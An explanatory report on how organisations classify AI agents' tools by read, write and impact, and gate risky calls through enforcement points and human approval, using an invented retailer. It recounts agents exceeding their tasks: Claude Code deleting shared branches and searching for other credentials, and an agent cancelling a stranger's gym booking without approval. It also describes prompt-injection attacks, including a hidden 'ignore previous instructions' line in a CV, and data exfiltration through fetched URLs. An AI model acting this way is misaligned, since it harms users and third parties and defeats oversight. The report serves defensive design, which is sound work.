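# Tool registries for AI agents: classifying tools by read, write and impact, and gating risky calls with human approval

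## What are agent tools, tool registries and approval gates?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is an operation that the agent may request from other software, such as searching a shop's orders or issuing a refund. When a model has tools, its mistakes can take money out of an account or delete a customer's record. Organisations that deploy agents therefore increasingly keep a tool registry, a catalogue of the tools their agents may use, with an owner, a version and a risk label for each. Many also want the riskier tools to have an approval gate, where software holds a request until an authorised person approves or rejects it.

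The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that the word "agent" has no settled definition, but most descriptions list similar parts. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released jointly with the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and four other national agencies, lists a language model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocommunications regulator, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do. It depends on the agent's tools and its permissions on them, so a tool registry limits it. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to act. It depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved, so an approval gate limits it.

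### How an agent acts

The rest of this report uses an invented example of an online retailer whose customer-support agent has eight tools. Four are reads, which retrieve information and change nothing. The other four are writes, which create, change, send or delete something.

| Tool | What a call does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| search_orders | Finds orders by customer, date or number | Read |
| read_customer_record | Retrieves one customer's details | Read |
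| fetch_web_page | Retrieves a page from the public web, such as a courier's tracking page | Read |
| export_customer_list | Retrieves many customers' details at once, as a file | Read |
| draft_reply | Saves a draft answer | Write |
| send_email | Sends a message | Write |
| issue_refund | Pays money back | Write |
| delete_customer_record | Removes a customer's record | Write |

The model cannot open the order database or move money. It produces output, and other software acts on that output. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* has it. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for the money back:

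1. The retailer's application sends the model the customer's message along with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a request to run one tool with particular arguments. Here it names search_orders and supplies the customer's email address.
3. The application reads the request and runs the search.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, with the conversation so far.
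5. The model either emits another tool call, perhaps issue_refund with an order number and an amount, or writes its final answer, and the loop ends.

When a model requests a tool call, the application receives the tool's name and exact arguments before executing the call, so it can still decline. An enforcement point is software that runs between the request and the execution and can allow, hold or refuse the call. A single reply from the model may contain several tool calls, so the enforcement point has to check each one.

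The retailer cannot always use this gap. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own infrastructure, and those calls have usually finished by the time the customer's application sees them. If the retailer used Anthropic's hosted version of fetch_web_page, its own code would usually have no chance to hold a fetch. A developer can also lose the gap by handing the whole loop to a ready-made "tool runner", which runs each tool when the model calls it. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* directs developers who want human approval to write the loop themselves.

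### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for agents to discover and call tools. A server offers the tools, and a host application runs the model and forwards its calls. For the retailer, a payments company might run a server that offers issue_refund, while the support application is the host. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

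The protocol makes the host responsible for most of the control. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and consent, and servers receive only the context they need, never the whole conversation. The payments server can verify that an order exists and that the refund does not exceed the price, but it cannot check whether the customer asked for a refund, because it never receives the complaint. Any check of the call against the task has to happen on the host's side, or in software that receives the conversation from the host.

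The protocol does not supply the check either. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that MCP has no built-in point where software evaluates policy before a call runs. An organisation that connects its agent through MCP gets a uniform way of calling tools, but has to build or buy the enforcement point.

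### How a call goes wrong

The best first-hand account of bad tool calls is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on an internal log of incidents with Anthropic's agents to describe what goes wrong in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The examples show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, since Anthropic does not report how many calls the log covers.

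Sometimes the agent exceeds its task. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible. In another case, the agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager. The agent is pursuing the user's goal, but by means the user never approved. The retailer's agent would be overeager if it called delete_customer_record when a customer asked only to stop receiving marketing emails.

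In other cases the agent acts on the wrong target. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs running on a shared cluster of computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. At the retailer, the same error would send a refund to the wrong one of two customers called J. Martin. IMDA lists related errors, including calling the wrong tool, calling the right tool with the wrong input, and calling a tool that does not exist. The last is usually harmless because an MCP server answers a call to an unknown tool with an error, but the other two produce valid requests that run. Careful design prevents some of these errors. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in an argument that the application already knows, so if the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the code should supply the order number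 for the refund.

The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. Language models are vulnerable because they receive commands and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart. For that reason, the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

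The support agent reads text from strangers. A web page it fetches, or a message from someone posing as a customer, could contain an instruction to export the customer list and email it to an outside address. Both resulting tool calls would be well formed. The model also reads the tools' descriptions, and Microsoft warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in them.

Anthropic's analysis includes a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own. The company reports that it does not currently see this in practice, though it checks for it in each model it releases. Its defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. Controlling tool calls is appealing largely because an enforcement point can stop the export of the customer list without anyone having to determine whether the agent was careless, confused or hijacked.

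### Why a registry needs an enforcement point

An MCP server returns a list of the tools it offers, while a registry records which tools the organisation has examined and approved. A registry is useful partly because it keeps tool definitions in one place. *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that when each team keeps its own definitions, teams build the same tool twice, and agents guess at argument formats and call withdrawn tools.

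A registry doesn't stop a dangerous call unless software enforces it. If the retailer's registry is only a page on the company wiki, it can mark delete_customer_record as needing a supervisor's approval, but no software checks the page. When the model emits the call, the application runs it and deletes the record. In *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments*, AWS lists keeping the registry as a static document among the common mistakes and says a registry "must be enforced at runtime to be effective".

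At runtime, the enforcement point receives a tool call, looks up the tool in the registry and handles the call according to the tool's entry. It refuses the call if the tool is missing or its version differs from the one the organisation reviewed. This works only if the agent can't bypass the enforcement point. For example, an agent that finds the password to the retailer's database in a file could delete customer records directly, without calling delete_customer_record.

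Sending every call through one place is not enough either. AWS sells a gateway for agents' traffic, but according to its guidance, the gateway alone refuses nothing by default, so once a developer adds a tool, any agent that reaches the gateway can use it. A separate policy layer has to deny whatever nobody has expressly permitted. For programmers' tools, AWS also describes a list of approved servers that each client program fetches when it starts and then refreshes, typically every 24 hours. A server that the security team removes from the list at noon could therefore stay in use until the next day. An enforcement point that checks the registry at every call avoids this delay.

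### A gate is not an instruction

The retailer could try to get the same protection more simply by adding "Always ask a supervisor before refunding more than $100" to the agent's prompt, but that instruction is not an approval gate. It works only if the model outputs a question to the supervisor instead of a call to issue_refund. If the model outputs the call anyway, the application pays the refund. With a gate, the application's own code holds the refund until the supervisor answers, regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

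Security guidance almost unanimously recommends enforcing controls in the system rather than in the prompt. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* argues that human review of consequential writes "belongs in the execution path, not the prompt", because an attacker can manipulate a prompt. IMDA also prefers system controls, because an agent may bypass or "forget" safeguards in its prompt. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports similar advice from SANS, a security training organisation.

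There is more advice than measurement on this subject. Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent whose only protection was safety instructions in its prompt, and reported that 26.67% of the adversarial attempts succeeded, or 12 of the 45. The test was small and internal, and Microsoft used it to introduce a toolkit it had built for the problem. A different model or set of attacks would give a different figure. But even a much lower success rate would justify a gate, because an attacker who can write to the retailer's support address can try as often as they like.

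OpenAI recommends telling the model in its prompt when to use each tool and when not to. A model that follows these instructions will make fewer bad requests, and the approval gate is there to stop the ones it still makes.

An approval gate takes up people's time, and how much depends on the number of calls it holds. The retailer's agent makes 1,200 tool calls in an eight-hour day (the volumes are invented too). If every call needed approval, someone would get a new request every 24 seconds. Of the 1,200 calls, 976 are reads and 224 are writes, so gating only the writes would produce a request about every two minutes. Eighty calls are high-impact, meaning that a wrong one could do serious harm, and gating only those would produce a request every six minutes. Of the 80, 76 are writes and four are reads that export the customer list in bulk. A gate on writes alone would let those four exports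 through without approval.

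## Why does it matter whether a tool reads or writes?

A mistaken read usually does little harm. If the support agent searches for the wrong customer's orders, it can search again, but if it refunds the wrong customer, the retailer has to try to get the money back. A read also seldom completes an attack. If a hidden instruction makes the agent look up a stranger's home address, the attacker gains nothing until the agent sends the address somewhere. That normally takes another call, which the enforcement point can still stop.

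Reads also make up 976 of the retailer's 1,200 daily calls, so a rule that checks only writes would let most calls run immediately. The rule needs just one yes-or-no label per tool. It fails for some tools, mostly read tools that send data out or return a lot of it.

### Safe methods and read-only tokens

Web software has relied on this distinction for decades. In HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with web servers, every request has a method. GET retrieves a page, POST submits something such as a form, and DELETE removes something. Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the 1999 standard for HTTP/1.1, classes GET as "safe", meaning that it should only retrieve. Browsers can then present the other methods differently, so that users know when they are requesting a possibly unsafe action. An approval gate on writes applies the same idea to agents.

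Another HTTP label, "idempotent", means that sending a request several times has the same effect as sending it once. If a program loses its connection before the reply arrives, it can send an idempotent request again. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), an early relative of the tool registry, marks every method yes or no for both labels. GET is safe and idempotent, while DELETE is idempotent but not safe. Similarly, calling the retailer's delete_customer_record tool twice does no more damage than calling it once, but the first call still deletes the record. Retrying issue_refund could pay the customer twice.

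Fielding also points out that a series of requests may not be idempotent even if every request in it is. For example, a program might read an account balance and then set the balance to that figure plus $10. Repeating either request alone changes nothing further, but repeating the pair adds another $10.

Labels like these help only when they are accurate. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links in advance so that pages would open faster. Some web applications had put "delete this" behind an ordinary link, which sends a GET request, so they had in effect labelled a write as a read. As Simon Willison (2005) described in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, when Web Accelerator acted on that label and loaded the links, it could in effect click every one of them. It also bypassed the confirmation prompts that developers had added to the pages.

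Reads can also be mislabelled as writes. A GET request has to carry a search's filters in the web address, so a search with many filters can exceed length limits and leak into servers' access logs (InfoQ, 2026). Developers can send the search by POST instead, but other software then has to assume that the request changes something. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), published by the internet's standards body as RFC 10008 in June 2026, defines a method that is safe, like GET, but can carry the search in the body of the request. An organisation that labels its tools automatically by HTTP method should expect some POST searches to be marked as writes.

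Access tokens apply the distinction to permissions. A token is a credential that lets a program act on someone's account, and its scope limits what the program may do there. If the support agent held a read-only token for the order system, the system would refuse any change, even if the agent bypassed the enforcement point. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023) extends the common standard for such tokens. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell consider scopes adequate for a request like read access to a profile, but too coarse for a request to pay 45 euros to one merchant, or to read one directory and write to one file. Their extension lets a program specify the amount, the payee or the file. It keeps "read" and "write" as possible actions, but each service decides what the words cover. In one example, permission to write includes permission to read.

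### Local and external reads

According to IMDA, an agent's action-space depends on both whether its tools read or write and which systems they can reach: a sealed test environment, the organisation's own systems, or external services. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that examined why the systems a tool can reach matter for reads.

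Shavit used logged runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, chat, travel and banking tasks while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The defence works in two steps:

1. Before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written, a language model takes the user's request and the list of tools and writes a plan. The plan gives the tools the task needs, some of their arguments and sometimes their order.
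2. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the plan and flags any call that does not fit.

The audit stopped most attacks but also flagged a quarter of harmless calls. In one set of plans, 32 of the 73 harmless calls it flagged only read the user's own data, most often chat channels.

Shavit therefore sorted the benchmark's 69 tools by hand, from their descriptions, before running the experiment. Forty-four were local reads, which retrieve the user's own mail, calendar, files, chat, travel or banking data and have no outside effect. Twenty-four were writes or outward actions. The remaining tool, get_webpage, was an external read.

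Local reads could skip the audit. The reasoning was that a look-up does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, and the audit still checks those calls. The tool get_webpage could not skip it, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the server. Shavit also tested letting get_webpage skip the audit, with the following results on the 76 tasks held back for testing.

| Calls that skip the audit | Harmless calls flagged | Attacks that got through |
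|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 2.0% |
| Local reads | 13.9% | 2.0% |
| Local reads and get_webpage | 8.6% | 5.8% |

Without any defence, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded. Exempting the local reads nearly halved the false alarms without letting more attacks through, but exempting one more tool nearly tripled the number of successful attacks.

Exempting local reads could hardly have changed the 2.0% figure, because Shavit counts an attack as stopped if the audit flags its first malicious call that is not a local read. It is more informative that all but two of the successful attacks on the test tasks included an identifiable call of that kind, which the audit could catch. The exemption does remove some early warning. If the audit has to catch the first malicious call of any type, misses rise from 3.3% to 11.4%, because some attacks begin with a local read such as an email search.

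The percentages also come from an old agent that ran a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Shavit tried 20 attacks on an undefended agent running GPT-5.2, none succeeded. Because the experiment replayed old logs, it could not test whether a blocked agent would find another route. The ranking of the tools will probably hold up better than the percentages, since it depends mainly on what an attacker needs to do. But an attacker who could leak data through local reads alone would evade this audit.

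*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), an access-control system for agents, has a "write/execute" category for tools that change data or contact an outside party. Under that definition, an external read such as the retailer's fetch_web_page belongs with the writes, although it changes nothing in the retailer's systems.

### Reads that do harm

A tool that only reads web pages can still leak data, because the owner of a web server can see every address requested from it. If an agent fetches a page whose address ends in a customer's phone number, it has sent that number to the server's owner. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that any tool able to make a web request can leak data this way, even one that only loads an image. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of such incidents, includes one from July 2026 in which a researcher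 got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the addresses of pages it fetched. Anthropic had already restricted which addresses the tool could open, and it has since closed the gap.

Those fetches were safe by HTTP's definition. Most servers log each request, but HTTP does not count the log entry as a change that the client asked for. An attacker who runs the server can read the stolen data from that entry.

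In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a bank customer has to consent before a program can read their account's balances and transactions, just as they would before a payment. Shavit's audit lets an agent read the user's own banking data without a check. The two are compatible because the bank's customer is deciding whether the program should have the data at all, while Shavit assumes the user has already decided that and looks for calls that an attacker caused.

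The support agent reads other people's data, which is riskier. Suppose someone posing as J. Martin asks in a chat which delivery address is on file, and the agent's final answer goes straight back to them. The agent has disclosed the address after a single read, without making a write call that a gate could hold for approval, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

A wrong call to export_customer_list exposes everyone on the list, whereas a wrong look-up exposes one person, yet a read-only token for customer records could allow both. Gating only the export would leave a way round it, because an agent could call read_customer_record thousands of times instead. To address this sort of accumulation, Du and colleagues' system limits the total number of tool calls, write/execute calls and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in each run. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past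 harmless runs on similar tasks. When a call would exceed a limit, the system holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. A limit on total calls would interrupt thousands of look-ups, but it might not interrupt ten.

Finally, some reads cost money. If the courier charged ten cents per tracking query, the query would still change nothing, but an agent stuck in a loop could run up a large bill. Similarly, HTTP treats following an advertisement's link as a safe request, even though it often charges the advertiser. Fielding justifies this by arguing that users cannot be held accountable for side effects they did not request. That may settle who is to blame, but the retailer would still have to pay for the agent's queries.

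### The lethal trifecta

Several of these cases depend on what else the agent can do. Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

An attacker plants an instruction in untrusted content, and the agent follows it, reads private data and sends that data out. This attack fails if the agent can't read untrusted content, can't access private data or can't communicate with the outside.

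A single server can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. The read/write distinction works well there because publishing a change is a write, so a read-only mode would remove it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

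More often the user assembles the combination from separate tools. The maintainers therefore describe the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". Their example is search_emails, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. An agent that can search email but has no way to send anything out cannot leak what it finds. If someone adds a web-fetching tool to the session, the agent could use it to leak the emails, even though search_emails is unchanged. A reviewer who had correctly labelled search_emails a harmless read a month earlier could not have known that the other tool would be added.

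As one remedy, the maintainers discuss having the host treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content. From then on, the host blocks any call that could send data out, or asks a person to approve it. This suits an assistant that works mostly on internal documents, since its sessions would often stay untainted. The retailer's sessions begin with a message from a stranger, so the host would have to block or seek approval for every email and web fetch from the start.

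The alternative is to remove one of the capabilities. Willison generally finds outside communication the easiest to cut, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does this for ChatGPT by limiting outbound network requests. The retailer could similarly restrict fetch_web_page to its couriers' tracking pages. A list of approved sites needs upkeep, however. Willison records a case from September 2025 in which researchers bought a lapsed domain that was still on a Salesforce agent's approved list and used it to extract sales contacts.

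Email is harder to restrict, because the support agent has to answer the people who write in, and one of them may be the attacker. It makes more sense to limit the private data the agent can read. If each session could open only the record of the customer who wrote, and the retailer had verified that customer's identity, an attacker whose injection succeeded could steal little more than their own details. The bulk export would then not be available in support sessions.

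Injections succeed less often now than when Willison described the trifecta. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 attempts worked against three of its models, running in Claude Code under a mode that screens the agent's actions. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and the leak through web addresses became public in the same month as the tested versions. A retailer with a public support address also has to expect more than 720 attempts.

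### The retailer's eight tools

The table shows each tool's label and what the tool contributes to the trifecta. The customers' messages supply untrusted content before the agent calls any tool.

| Tool | Label | Contribution to the trifecta | Is the label a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_orders | Read | Private data | Yes, if limited to the customer who wrote |
| read_customer_record | Read | Private data | Yes, if limited to the customer who wrote |
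| fetch_web_page | Read | Untrusted content and outside communication | No, too lenient |
| export_customer_list | Read | Private data in bulk | No, too lenient |
| draft_reply | Write | None | No, too strict |
| send_email | Write | Outside communication | Yes |
| issue_refund | Write | None | Yes |
| delete_customer_record | Write | None | Yes |

The read or write label is a poor guide to risk for three of the eight tools. Two are read tools that can do serious harm, and the third is a write tool that can do almost none, because the draft it creates stays inside the company and an employee can discard it.

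The trifecta would be a poor replacement for the read/write label because it covers only data theft. The write label is a better warning for refunds and deletions, which the trifecta leaves out. These are among the most damaging calls the agent can make, and an overeager agent can make them without any attacker.

The distinction between reads and writes is still crude. Requiring approval for every write would catch the retailer's 76 high-impact writes each day, but a supervisor would also have to review 148 that could do no serious harm, including drafts. Picking out the 76 requires grading each call by how much harm it could do.

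## How is the impact of a tool call graded?

A call's impact level grades the harm the call could do if it were wrong. In the simple scheme in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* (2025), developers rate each tool low, medium or high according to whether it reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The guide's examples of high-risk actions are cancelling customers' orders, authorising large refunds and making payments.

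The large refund is an awkward example, because the scheme rates tools and the retailer has one tool, issue_refund, for refunds of every size. Whether the retailer rates that tool medium or high, a $5 refund gets the same grade as a $5,000 one. OpenAI offers its factors as examples, and a retailer would want to add a few more.

### Five dimensions of harm

- Reversibility is whether someone can undo the effect, how completely and for how long. The retailer can discard a draft reply at any time but cannot recall an email.
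- Scale is the number of records or people the call touches. A bulk export ranks far above a single look-up.
- Money is what the call could cost. Sending $15 to the wrong J. Martin is a nuisance, while sending $1,500 may be worth a legal letter.
- Data sensitivity is how much harm disclosure would do. Few people would mind a stranger learning when their parcel arrives, but a home address could endanger a customer who is hiding from a former partner.
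- Effect on outsiders is whether the call affects people who have no part in the task. If the agent emails the courier to say that the driver stole a parcel, the driver could lose work over it.

The grade leaves out how likely the call is to be wrong. A $2,000 refund has the same impact whether the agent gets one refund in ten wrong or one in ten thousand.

An organisation also has to decide how to combine the five dimensions. Deleting one customer's record affects one person and costs no money, so averaging the grades would make it look mild. Using the highest grade on any one dimension avoids this, but more calls are then graded as high impact.

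### Three schemes from 2026

Three research papers from 2026 grade impact in more detail, each for a different purpose. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) studies agents that run on a small local model and hand some steps to a larger one. The system estimates how likely the small model's next call is to be wrong, and separately assigns the call a tier based on how serious it is. The higher the tier, the lower the estimated chance of error must be before the small model is allowed to act.

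*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with tool libraries too large to show an agent in full. A search step picks a few tools for each task, and the paper uses the grades to keep needlessly risky tools out of that selection. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives every tool a weight and combines the weights into a score for the agent, so that banks know which of their agents need the strictest testing.

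| Scheme | What gets a grade | Levels, from least to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Younesi | Each call | R0: reads. R1: reversible changes with little effect, such as an unsent draft. R2: changes that outsiders can see, or that involve money or privacy. R3: destructive or hard-to-reverse actions |
| Li and colleagues | Each tool | L1: reads without sensitive data. L2: minor reversible actions, or access to non-sensitive personal data. L3: access to sensitive data, or lasting changes. L4: irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions. L5: large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy |
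| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Each agent, from its tools' weights | 0.5: reads of internal data. 1: reads from an external service. 2.5: reversible writes. 5: irreversible writes, such as wire transfers |

The three schemes roughly agree about the retailer's writes. Two rank a draft near the bottom and the third ranks it in the middle, while all three rank a permanent deletion at or near the top. They disagree about export_customer_list. Narayanan and Nagaraj's classes give it a weight of 0.5, the same as looking up one order, because it reads internal data. Li and colleagues' wording puts it at L3 at least, and a big enough list might reach L5. Younesi wants a bulk export to rank above a narrow read, but the definition of R0 covers both.

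None of the three schemes has a dollar threshold for changing the grade, so the $5 refund and the $5,000 refund would get the same grade under each. The schemes are also based on their authors' judgement rather than on records of harm. Younesi calls the tiers a research annotation, not a security standard.

Severe grades were rare in the public tool collections that Li and colleagues labelled. Of 6,108 tools, 94% were L1 or L2, and 141 were L4 or L5. The share of tools graded L3 or above varied widely, from 13.5% in one collection to 1.8% in the other, so an organisation can't assume that its own tools will follow either pattern.

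Grades are also useful in testing, because a success rate counts a botched search and a botched payment equally. In a test of 52 single-step tasks, two of the methods Younesi compared for deciding when to use the larger model had the same success rate, 82.7%, but one executed four wrong calls at R2 or above and the other two. Those numbers are too small to rank the methods, but the success rate alone would not have shown the difference. Younesi found no clear sign that giving the system the tiers made it more accurate. It completed just as many tasks without them when the same share of steps went to the larger model.

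### Why adding up the weights misleads

Narayanan and Nagaraj need one number per agent. They start from an impact score I between 1 and 10, for the worst harm a wrong output could do, and an autonomy score A between 1 and 5, for how little people oversee the agent. The simplest formula multiplies the two and adds the weight of every tool:

naive score = I × A + sum of tool weights

The test case is an invented bank with 17 agents. One, AG-17, indexes the company's logs and documents. It can only read, with I = 2 and A = 1, but it has 60 tools. Its naive score is 2 + 60 × 0.5 = 32. Another agent sends alerts when the bank breaches a limit. It has I = 7, A = 3 and tools with a total weight of 9.5, so it scores 30.5. The indexer gets the higher risk score only because it has so many harmless tools.

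Narayanan and Nagaraj fix this by capping the sum of the weights at 20 and giving it less influence:

score = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × (sum of tool weights, at most 20)

The indexer now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, and the alerting agent scores 16.4. Tools can add at most 8 points and the middle risk tier starts at 15.2, so the number of tools alone cannot move an agent out of the lowest tier.

The cap can also give agents with very different powers the same tool score. The retailer's eight tools weigh 0.5 each for the order search, the customer look-up and the export, 1 for the web fetch, 2.5 for the draft, and 5 each for emails, refunds and deletions. They add up to exactly 20, which is the cap. An agent that can pay out money and delete customer records therefore has the same tool score as one that can only read logs, and a fourth or fifth irreversible tool would not raise its score.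 The two agents can then differ only in I and A, which people assign by judgement.

A total may still help a bank decide how thoroughly to test an agent before using it. But a total can't determine which of the agent's calls an enforcement point should hold, because that depends on the individual call.

### Grading the call and its arguments

Younesi assigns the tier based on both the tool and its arguments. Suppose the retailer added a tool that deletes all customer records matching a filter. A call filtered to one test account removes a record nobody needs, but a call with no filter empties the database. A single grade for the tool would be wrong for one of those calls.

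Li and colleagues grade the tool because their system has to choose tools before the agent has made any call, and they list this as a limitation. If issue_refund is left off the list because of its grade, the agent can't issue even the $5 refund. On the larger of their two sets of test requests, their trained system filled 18.8% of the places in its five-tool lists with tools at L3 or above when it ranked tools only by relevance. Penalising risk and adding a strict filter cut that to 7.3%, but for requests that needed a tool at L3 or above, the share of lists containing a suitable one fell from 66% to 40%.

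The enforcement point receives the exact arguments before a call runs, so it can grade each call instead of giving the tool one fixed grade. For example, the registry entry for issue_refund can hold a rule that sets the grade based on the refund amount. If an argument is missing or the rule does not cover it, the sensible default is the highest grade.

A tool call's arguments do not always show how much it will change. A filter for customers who last ordered before 2020 might match three records or thirty thousand. In a practitioner's blog post, *The Expensive-to-Undo Tool Taxonomy*, Pan recommends a dry run for permanent deletions, in which software works out exactly which rows the call would delete without deleting them. The enforcement point can use the number of rows to grade the call. The real deletion should then name those rows, because the filter may match more of them by the time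 the deletion runs.

Other grades depend on facts outside the call. Reading J. Martin's record is routine if J. Martin wrote in but serious if someone else did, even though the call's arguments are the same. The retailer's application has to supply the customer's verified identity, because the agent may be relying on what an impostor told it.

### Small calls that add up

Grading calls one at a time can miss the combined impact of many small calls. If refunds above $100 are high-impact, an agent could refund $90 to each of fifty customers, $4,500 in all, without making any high-impact calls. This could happen without malice on the agent's part, for example if a customer's message persuaded it that a whole batch of parcels was faulty.

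The grade should reflect the running total of refunds as well as the amount of each one. A total per customer catches a $300 refund split into four payments of $75, but the retailer also needs a daily total across all customers to catch refunds spread over fifty of them. The enforcement point therefore has to record earlier calls, and the totals have to cover every copy of the agent, or each copy would get its own limit.

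Calls that run at the same time are harder to grade. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Each price fits the budget and both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. A check against the money already spent could pass both, because neither payment would be recorded yet. To prevent this, the enforcement point would have to reserve the amount when it allows a call, before the payment happens.

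Amounts of money are easy to add up across calls, but the risks of some combinations have no common unit. As with the lethal trifecta, a harmless read followed by a routine email can leak a secret. Pan concludes that a plan's risk depends on the path through its calls and can exceed the risk of its riskiest tool. The retailer could therefore raise the grade of an email when the agent has read data about anyone other than the recipient.

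### Why reversibility is not one scale

When the agent finds that the trip is over budget, it abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid 900 euros for a flight they won't take. The agent made both bookings with ordinary reservation tools, and only the ticket's terms made the flight purchase irreversible.

Pan's post sorts actions into six classes, mainly by how someone could undo them. One class covers actions that can be cleanly undone, such as editing a draft. Two classes fall between reversible and irreversible. In one, the only remedy is a compensating action, a later step that roughly makes up for the first, such as sending a correction after a wrong email. In the other, actions are reversible until a deadline, such as a deletion that keeps the data for 30 days. Two more classes separate permanent actions that only the organisation sees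 from those that outsiders see at once. The remaining class covers actions that change who may do what, such as granting someone access. Access is easy to revoke, but revoking it does not undo whatever the person did with it.

Trofimov and Novikov go further and argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible will do. They look at five properties of a call:

- whether repeating it has any further effect;
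- whether another call can undo it;
- when its effect becomes visible outside, and who controls that;
- whether the same call always has the same effect;
- whether its order relative to other calls matters.

Whether a call is safe to repeat is independent of whether it is safe to reorder, so one call can be safer than another in one respect and riskier in the other. If the retailer had a tool that added $10 of store credit, two such calls could run in either order, but an accidental repeat would give away another $10. Repeating a deletion has no further effect, but it matters a great deal whether the deletion runs before or after the agent copies the record.

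A call can also be hard to undo because the agent can't tell whether it happened. Suppose the agent issues a refund and the connection drops before the payments server replies. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice. If it assumes the refund went through, the customer may get nothing. If it reverses the refund to be safe, it may charge the customer for money they never received. Trofimov and Novikov show that the tool has to provide the solution. The payments server could let the agent look up the refund's status, or recognise a repeated request by its number and pay only once. MCP's standard annotations have no field for either a status look-up or an undo. A refund may be reversible in principle while the agent has no safe way to reverse it, and a registry that records only "reversible" would miss this.

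Compensation cannot fully undo a tool call once other people have reacted to it. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has already acted on it. The agent can retract its message but cannot undo what the supplier did in response. They conclude that the only reliable control is to decide whether and when outsiders see the offer.

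The same holds for many purchases. A price quote would have shown the 1,600-euro total before the agent bought anything, and a hold that expires automatically would have kept the seat without committing the money. Where a service offers quotes or holds, an organisation can replace one high-impact call with a harmless call followed by a better-informed one. Some tasks don't allow this; for example, an agent negotiating a price can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer.

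### The gym booking

A case from Australia shows how a call can look minor on most dimensions and still do harm that the agent can't repair. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts an ABC News report about a man named Andrew, who had asked an agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

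Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, and it replied that it could not. Australia's signals directorate, ASD (2026), published a notice about the incident the day after the ABC report, and stressed that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The details come largely from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products.

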